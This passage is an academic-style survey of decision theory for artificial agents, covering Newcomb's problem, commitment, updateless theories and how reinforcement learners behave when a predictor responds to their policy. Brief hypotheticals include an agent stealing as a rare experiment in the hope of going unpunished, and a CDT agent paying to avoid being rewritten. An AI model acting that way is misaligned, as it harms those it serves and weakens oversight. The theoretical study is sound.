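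The comparison also depends on which agents we include. Agents with a policy of one-boxing when the box is full are far richer on average across everyone who faces transparent boxes, but if we count only the agents that see a full box, the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more. Only one in a hundred of the agents that always two-box sees a full box, which matters a great deal to someone designing an agent. The two sides disagree about whether it should matter to an agent that is already looking at the million, and comparing the agents' wealth can't resolve that disagreement.

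Greene's approach has a limit that matters for agents with installed policies. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent existed, the agent's adopting a decision theory can't have influenced the forecast. In that case, he says, we might be measuring the success of whatever produced the agent rather than how rationally the agent decides.

### What causal decision theory allows

Yudkowsky notes in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) that, under every decision theory, an agent that can bind itself to one-box before the prediction should do so.

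Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a contract that costs $300,000 to sign and makes the agent pay $2,000 if it two-boxes. After signing, the agent earns $1,000 more by one-boxing, whatever is in the opaque box. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.99, signing before the forecast is worth $690,000, compared with $11,000 for not signing, so a CDT agent signs. After the forecast, signing can't affect the contents of the box, so the CDT agent refuses. An EDT agent doesn't need the contract at either point, because it expects to one-box anyway. With transparent boxes, EDT agents would want a similar contract, since they would otherwise take both boxes on seeing the million.

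An agent that can rewrite its own program can commit to a policy without a contract. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. After the copying, CDT recommends against the same change, because it would no longer affect the copy. A CDT agent would therefore turn itself into one that does well only against predictions based on the agent after the rewrite.

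A blackmailer with an old copy of the agent's code could exploit this. Suppose the agent can still rewrite itself to refuse all demands before the blackmailer decides whether to release the virus. Let p be the probability that the blackmailer releases it. By CDT's reasoning, rewriting costs 150p million dollars and not rewriting costs 100p million, so the agent doesn't rewrite itself. The blackmailer can work this out from the old code and releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent could be willing to pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten. They think even an updateless version of CDT would make this mistake. Barnett disagrees, because on his account the original code is the agent's policy, so intervening on the policy also changes what the blackmailer predicts.

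CDT therefore allows an agent to commit itself to future acts, but not to act now on a commitment it would have made if it had had the chance. Updateless theories recommend acting on such commitments.

### Can the agent choose its policy now?

A causal decision theorist will object that an agent standing in front of the boxes can choose only an act. Its policy is already in place, and the predictor has already examined it.

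Barnett replies that a policy is a collection of pairs, each consisting of a decision problem and an act, so an agent that is free to choose its act in this problem is also free to choose among policies that differ only in the act they pair with this problem. By choosing to one-box, it chooses to have been the kind of agent that one-boxes. It follows that the agent can't one-box while having a policy of two-boxing, but not that its present choice determines what its policy was when the predictor examined it. A causal decision theorist can agree that act and policy must match and say that the earlier policy determines the act.

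Evaluating policies could also lead an agent to assume that it has behaved well in the past. Suppose a gym membership is worth $550 to you and costs $600, or $500 if you registered your interest last year. You can't remember whether you did, and you think the probability is p. The best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50, but joining now has an expected value of 100p − 50 dollars. You should join only if p is at least 0.5, even though joining was part of the best plan. Barnett's theory gives this answer because the policies it compares differ only in the present act. A theory that evaluates policies can therefore allow for doubts about one's own past, but only if it restricts which parts of the past the agent's policy can determine.

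### Knowingly taking less money

An agent that follows the best policy in the transparent problem leaves $1,000 behind even when it can see that taking the money would cost nothing. The philosopher Will MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest payoff.

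In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100, and taking Left is free. A predictor has simulated you and put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right. You see a bomb in Left, and you know you will never meet another agent or face another prediction. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left and burning to death, because if your procedure's output were Left, there would almost certainly be no bomb.

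Suppose the predictor is wrong once in a trillion predictions. A policy of taking Left even if there is a bomb saves you about $100 in nearly every case and kills you in one case in a trillion. It has the higher expected value unless you value your life at more than about $100 trillion. This explains why FDT recommends Left, but you can already see the bomb, and only people who don't see one save the $100.

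*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that such recommendations are easier to accept when described as cooperating with one's past self. This description works well when the past self had something to gain. In a case from Derek Parfit, your car breaks down in the desert, and a stranger will drive you home only if you promise a reward that you can't pay until you get there. You can't lie convincingly. Once you are home, CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money, so the stranger wouldn't believe your promise and would leave you behind. Barnett uses this case to argue that ignoring some of what one has observed can be a virtue, because it lets an agent give reliable assurances. The bomb case is harder because you may never have promised anything or even heard of the predictor before you saw the boxes.

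### Which earlier beliefs should the agent use?

An updateless agent has to ignore some of what it knows, and its choice may depend on how much it ignores. Suppose a rich psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives you $1,000,000, provided he predicts that you would have paid him $5 on tails. It lands tails, and he asks for the $5. Paying loses you $5 if you take the result into account, but if you ignore it, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−5) + ½ × 1,000,000 = $499,997.50. Barnett's agent ignores anything it has observed since its policy was formed, and therefore pays. Barnett admits that he knows of no compelling argument for paying in this case, and relies on the example of the stranded driver to make the rule attractive.

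Greene finds similar gaps in three older theories. David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. A plan to one-box maximised expected utility before the forecast but not after it, and Gauthier doesn't specify which time counts. Edward McClennen's agents evaluate a plan from the time they actually resolved to follow it. This doesn't help an agent that first hears of the predictor when it sees the boxes, since it has made no resolution to keep.

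Christopher Meacham's agents do what they would have bound themselves to do given their initial beliefs, the beliefs they would have with no evidence at all, even if they never resolved to do it. But an agent without evidence doesn't know whether the forecast has already happened. If the theory evaluates policies by their causal effects, a policy of one-boxing helps only if the forecast is still to come. With the usual prizes and a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing is the better policy only if the agent thinks the probability that the forecast is still to come is above 0.001. It is hard to see how an agent that knows nothing about the date could arrive at such a probability.

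Going back to the agent's own earlier beliefs doesn't always work either. The agent may never have known the rules of the psychologist's game without also knowing how the coin had landed. The theory then has to construct beliefs that the agent never had, containing only some of its present knowledge. Barnett's rule does this by fixing when the policy began, so an agent that is wrong about that time may also be wrong about which of its observations to ignore.

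## Which policy does an agent reach by learning from experience?

An agent can learn a policy by trial and error, without comparing policies or applying a decision theory. It faces the same problem many times, keeps track of the reward from each act, and favours the acts that brought high rewards. Whether it ends up one-boxing depends on how it learns and on whether the predictor can foresee its experiments.

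### Rewards that depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, usually models the environment as a Markov decision process. The current state and the agent's act determine the probabilities of the reward and of the next state. Bell and colleagues generalise this to Newcomblike decision processes, in which these probabilities can also depend directly on the agent's policy. A process consists of a set of states, a set of acts, a discount factor for later rewards, and two random functions:

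T(state, act, policy) = next state

R(state, act, next state, policy) = reward

Newcomb's problem needs only one state. In the version with a proportional predictor and prizes of 10 and 5, an agent that one-boxes with probability p gets 10p on average when it one-boxes and 10p + 5 when it two-boxes, while the expected value of its policy is 5 + 5p.

An action predictor would make the problem much easier for a learner, because each act would have a fixed average reward however often the agent took it. The problem would then be an ordinary Markov decision process. If the predictor's accuracy were above EDT's cut-off, a standard learner that tried both acts would learn to one-box, as EDT recommends, without calculating any conditional probabilities.

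Bell and colleagues study value-learning agents, which keep an estimate of how much each act pays. In a one-state problem, the agent updates the estimate for an act after taking it:

new estimate = (1 − s) · old estimate + s · reward

The step size s, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the latest reward gets. The agent also needs a rule for choosing acts. With probability 1 − ε, an epsilon-greedy agent takes the act with the highest estimate, and otherwise it tries another. A softmax agent chooses each act with probability proportional to e^(estimate/temperature), so it favours the act with the highest estimate more strongly as the temperature falls.

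### Ratifiable policies

A policy is strongly ratifiable if every act it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent has that policy. Bell and colleagues consider a value-learning agent that, in the long run, almost always takes the act it estimates to be best, and whose estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges. They prove that such an agent can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy. If its policy converged while it was still taking an inferior act, its estimates would become accurate and it would then take that act less often, so the policy could not have converged.

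In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays 5 more whatever p is, so constant two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy. It is also the worst policy, with a value of 5. The agent can't converge to the best policy, constant one-boxing, which is worth 10.

The agent's estimates for acts it rarely takes become accurate only if it keeps trying them. If it may stop, the policy it converges to need only be weakly ratifiable, which means that all the acts the policy takes have the same expected reward. Every constant policy meets this condition because it takes only one act. An agent that starts out one-boxing and soon stops experimenting can therefore keep one-boxing forever, earning 10 each time, because it never discovers that two-boxing would earn 15.

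Some optimal policies aren't even weakly ratifiable. Suppose an agent takes act A with probability p, and the rewards are

A: 1 − 100(p − ½)²

B: −100(p − ½)²

Act A always gives 1 more unit of reward than act B, but the environment heavily penalises any policy far from an even mixture of the two. The best policy takes A with probability p = 0.505. No value-learning agent that meets the conditions can converge to this policy, however little it explores, because any agent that takes both acts will learn that A gives more reward.

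At least one strongly ratifiable policy exists if the probabilities of rewards and next states change continuously with the policy. Each policy fixes these probabilities and so defines an environment in which some policies are best. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one policy is among the best in the environment it defines.

A ratifiable policy may not exist if the prediction changes discontinuously with the agent's probabilities. In Death in Damascus, suppose Death goes to Damascus if your probability of staying there is at least ½, and to Aleppo otherwise. Fleeing to Aleppo is then better for anyone who usually stays or who tosses a fair coin, and staying is better for anyone who usually flees, so no policy is ratifiable.

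A problem can also have several ratifiable policies with very different values. Suppose an agent plays a game with an opponent that draws its act from the same policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Three policies are strongly ratifiable: always choosing A (worth 2), always choosing B (worth 1), and choosing A with probability ⅓ (worth ⅔). An agent may therefore learn to always choose B and have no reason to change, although it would get twice as much by always choosing A.

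### Agents that never settle

Learning can fail to converge even if a ratifiable policy exists. In Death in Damascus, if Death chooses each city as often as the agent does, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An epsilon-greedy agent can't follow this policy, because it takes the act it currently ranks highest with probability 1 − ε. If it keeps exploring while ε shrinks towards zero, it can't converge to any policy.

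Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent currently favours staying. Staying yields 0.1 on average and fleeing yields 9.9, so the agent soon favours fleeing. Death then usually goes to Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. If the agent favours each city half the time, its record of choices will look like a series of fair coin tosses. But Death responds to the agent's current policy, not its long-run record, so the agent earns only 0.198 per round, while an agent that actually tossed a coin would earn 5.

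Softmax agents do better because they can mix acts in any proportion. Bell and colleagues tested them in a version where fleeing yields 5 instead of 0 if Death is in Aleppo. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to flee with probability ⅔. The agents reliably found it if their temperature fell slowly enough. But the researchers also constructed a problem with three acts in which softmax agents almost surely never converge. The only ratifiable policy there takes all three acts equally often, and an agent that gets close to it learns to move away.

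### What random exploration teaches

Random exploration can mislead an agent that is already doing well in Newcomb's problem. With the usual prizes, a proportional predictor and ε = 0.01, the average rewards are:

| The agent's habit | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, p = 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Two-boxing, p = 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent that usually one-boxes but occasionally takes both boxes learns that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. It does pay more on those occasions, because the predictor still expects the agent to one-box. But if the agent makes two-boxing its habit, the predictor comes to expect that, and the average reward from two-boxing falls from $991,000 to $11,000. The agent's comparison misses this drop because it only covers rewards earned while one-boxing was the habit.

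A softmax agent whose estimates stay current as its policy changes will move steadily towards two-boxing. With prizes of 10 and 5, its estimates for the two actions always differ by 5, so at a temperature of 1 the agent one-boxes with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7 per cent.

An epsilon-greedy agent changes its habit abruptly and may change back. Suppose the prizes are 10 and 5, ε stays at 0.01, and each estimate is the average of all past rewards from the act. While the agent's habit is one-boxing, two-boxing pays 14.9 on average and one-boxing pays 9.9. When the agent switches to two-boxing, two-boxing pays only 5.1 on average, so the estimate for two-boxing soon drops below 9.9 and the agent returns to one-boxing. The low reward from roughly one deliberate two-boxing offsets the high reward from each exploratory one. The agent therefore never settles on one-boxing, but it one-boxes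 about 98 per cent of the time.

The policy an agent learns depends on the policy it starts with. An agent that starts out two-boxing almost every time will probably continue to do so, because it earns 0.1 on average when it one-boxes and 5.1 when it two-boxes.

Bell and colleagues' results on long-run frequencies are consistent with this example. They prove that, if exploration dies out and the frequencies converge, all acts with a positive long-run frequency must have the same value when each is followed as a constant policy. One-boxing is worth 10 as a constant policy and two-boxing 5, so they can't both have a positive long-run frequency. The theorems don't rule out one-boxing's frequency approaching 100 per cent. The claim that value-learning agents can't converge to one-boxing is therefore about their policies, and some may still one-box most of the time.

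*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses a job interview to illustrate the problem with exploration. An agent is applying to be a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the theft might go unpredicted or unpunished, so it could be profitable. But if the agent stole routinely, the interviewer would see this and not hire it.

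Bell and colleagues give a similar example with driverless cars. Suppose a car experiments by choosing at random each day whether to drive cautiously or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the results might favour caution. Once drivers learn that such cars are always cautious, they may cut in front of them more often, which makes the cars' journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit that the experiment found.

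Refusing to explore isn't a good solution, because the agent may then never correct a false belief about an act it doesn't take. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path and knows that only a cosmic ray damaging its circuits could make it go right. It expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning if it did. If that is its only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the right path.

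### Exploring predictably

Abram Demski proposes in *Predictable Exploration* that agents should experiment in ways that others can foresee. If the predictor knows in advance which rounds are experiments and what the agent will do in them, the box will be full when the agent experiments with one-boxing and empty when it experiments with two-boxing. The agent then compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and learns to one-box.

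The first difficulty is that the agent may foresee its own experiments. Demski and Garrabrant explain that random exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it can treat experiments as a special case and fail to apply what it learns from them to ordinary rounds. An agent that can tell also runs into EDT's problem with acts that have probability zero. One way to keep an agent uncertain is to make it take a different act whenever it becomes too sure what it will do.

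Experiments can also go wrong in games with other players. In a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that foresees an experiment with cooperation may defect, and the agent will learn to defect too. Demski therefore suggests experimenting with policies instead of single acts. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the probability it assigns to the opponent cooperating. An opponent that foresees this policy has a reason to cooperate, and the agent can learn that the policy benefits it. But Demski concedes that some kinds of opponent would defect anyway, and that a shrewd one might defect to teach the agent to adopt a still more generous policy.

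Demski divides the decision into two stages so that others can predict the agent's experiments but the agent cannot. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical claims and improves them the longer it runs. After running the inductor briefly, the agent chooses a policy, sometimes at random as an experiment. It then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to the results. The experiment is unpredictable when the agent chooses the policy, but a predictor with more computing time can foresee it.

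*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) works out which policy the agent learns when the predictor can compute the agent's early choice of policy but has less computing time than the agent does at the second stage. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to its confidence that the agent will one-box, the agent learns to one-box every time. If the predictor fills the box only when the probability of one-boxing is at least 95 per cent, the agent learns to one-box slightly more often than that. With the usual prizes, the agent then earns almost $1,000,050, which is the maximum against a strict predictor with δ = 0.05.

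These results depend on when the first stage ends. If it ends too early, the agent chooses its policy using poor beliefs, and if it ends too late, the agent may already know the prediction and no longer see any benefit in one-boxing. The post gives no principle for choosing the time and calls the method "a dirty trick". The method also appears to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge, where a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment. According to a proof sketch in the post, the agent eventually refuses to cross except when experimenting, even if it started with the correct belief that crossing is safe when it isn't experimenting.

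### Learning from promises and whole policies

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a learner that one-boxes without estimating what its other options would have paid. It considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and promises a reward. The learner must satisfy two conditions:

- In the long run, its own estimates don't exceed the rewards it gets on average.
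- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner expects, the learner keeps testing it, and rejects it only if its record falls further and further short of its promises.

One way to build such a learner is to hold an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner pays its bid, chooses the act and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth, but each gets a small allowance so it can bid again later.

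Suppose the predictor foresees every choice, including those the learner makes to test a hypothesis. A hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and forecasts $1,000,000 is then right every time. If a hypothesis recommends two-boxing and forecasts $1,001,000, the learner gets only $1,000 whenever it follows the recommendation. The share of rounds in which the learner two-boxes therefore tends to zero.

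The learner's choice needn't be ratifiable. In another example, an agent can take a guaranteed reward of ½ or an offer that pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the ½, and nothing otherwise. An agent that takes the ½ knows that the offer would have paid 1. But the offer pays nothing whenever an agent takes it, so the learner settles on the ½.

The result for Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor foreseeing the tests. If the predictor responded only to the learner's usual behaviour, a hypothesis that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 could remain accurate as long as the learner rarely acted on it.

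Research on performative reinforcement learning, in which deploying a policy changes the environment, has produced a similar contrast. The usual method is repeated retraining, in which the agent adopts a policy, finds the best policy for the resulting environment, switches to it, and repeats. If the agent starts by always one-boxing, the predictor fills the box, and the best policy for that environment is two-boxing. Once the agent switches, the predictor leaves the box empty, and two-boxing is still best. Two-boxing is therefore "performatively stable", meaning that, like a strongly ratifiable policy, it is optimal in the environment it creates. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that repeated retraining can reach a stable policy, but only under strong assumptions about how sensitive the environment is to the policy. In Newcomb's problem, reaching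 the stable policy is no advantage because it is the worst one.

In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) look for the policy with the highest value after the environment has responded to it. Their algorithm makes small changes to the whole policy, measures the value of each changed policy in the environment it produces, and moves the policy in the direction that increases its value. With prizes of 10 and 5, an agent at p = 0.5 would find that p = 0.51 is worth 7.55 and p = 0.49 is worth 7.45, so it would one-box more often.

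Their proof requires the environment to change smoothly with the policy and the objective to include a bonus for randomising that is large enough compared with the environment's sensitivity to the policy. Small changes in policy can mislead an agent facing a threshold predictor. If the agent one-boxes with probability p = 0.3, one-boxing slightly more often loses some of the visible money and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent would move towards always two-boxing. It would have to try a value of p above ½ to discover the million.

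### An agent that knows how the predictor works

A third approach is to give the agent a model of how the predictor responds to policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests this with an agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making for agents whose models of the world may be incomplete. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those hypotheses.

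In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. The predictor responds to p and has accuracy α, following the formula given earlier for a policy predictor. The agent calculates the expected reward of each policy in a finite set and draws its act from the best one. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy, which was two-boxing when α was below 0.55 and one-boxing when it was above.

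The payoffs determine where the switch occurs. As in the standard problem, it occurs at ½ + k/(2m), where k is the small prize and m is the large one. With k = 1 and m = 10, that is 0.55.

| Accuracy | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

At exactly 0.55, every policy is worth $5.50. The same method found the best policy in Death in Damascus, where the agent has to randomise.

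The agent didn't learn any of this from experience. The researchers gave it the full table of payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the rule connecting the prediction to the agent's policy, and they note that this left nothing to learn. With everything known, the worst case equals the expected value, so any agent that used this model to compare whole policies would make the same choices. The experiment shows that policy search works when the model is right. It doesn't test how infra-Bayesianism handles unknown environments, which the researchers examine in other experiments without a predictor. It also doesn't distinguish the infra-Bayesian agent from an EDT agent, which would one-box above the same cut-off if it used α as the accuracy for each act.

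If the agent knew the rule but not the accuracy α, it could estimate α from how often the box was full. Always one-boxing would work well, because the box would then be full with probability α. Choosing by a fair coin toss would reveal nothing, because the box would be full half the time whatever α was. If an agent that didn't know the rule always one-boxed and found the million 90 per cent of the time, the predictor might be 90 per cent accurate, or it might fill nine boxes in ten without examining anyone. To find out which, the agent would have to adopt a different policy long enough to see whether the predictor responded.
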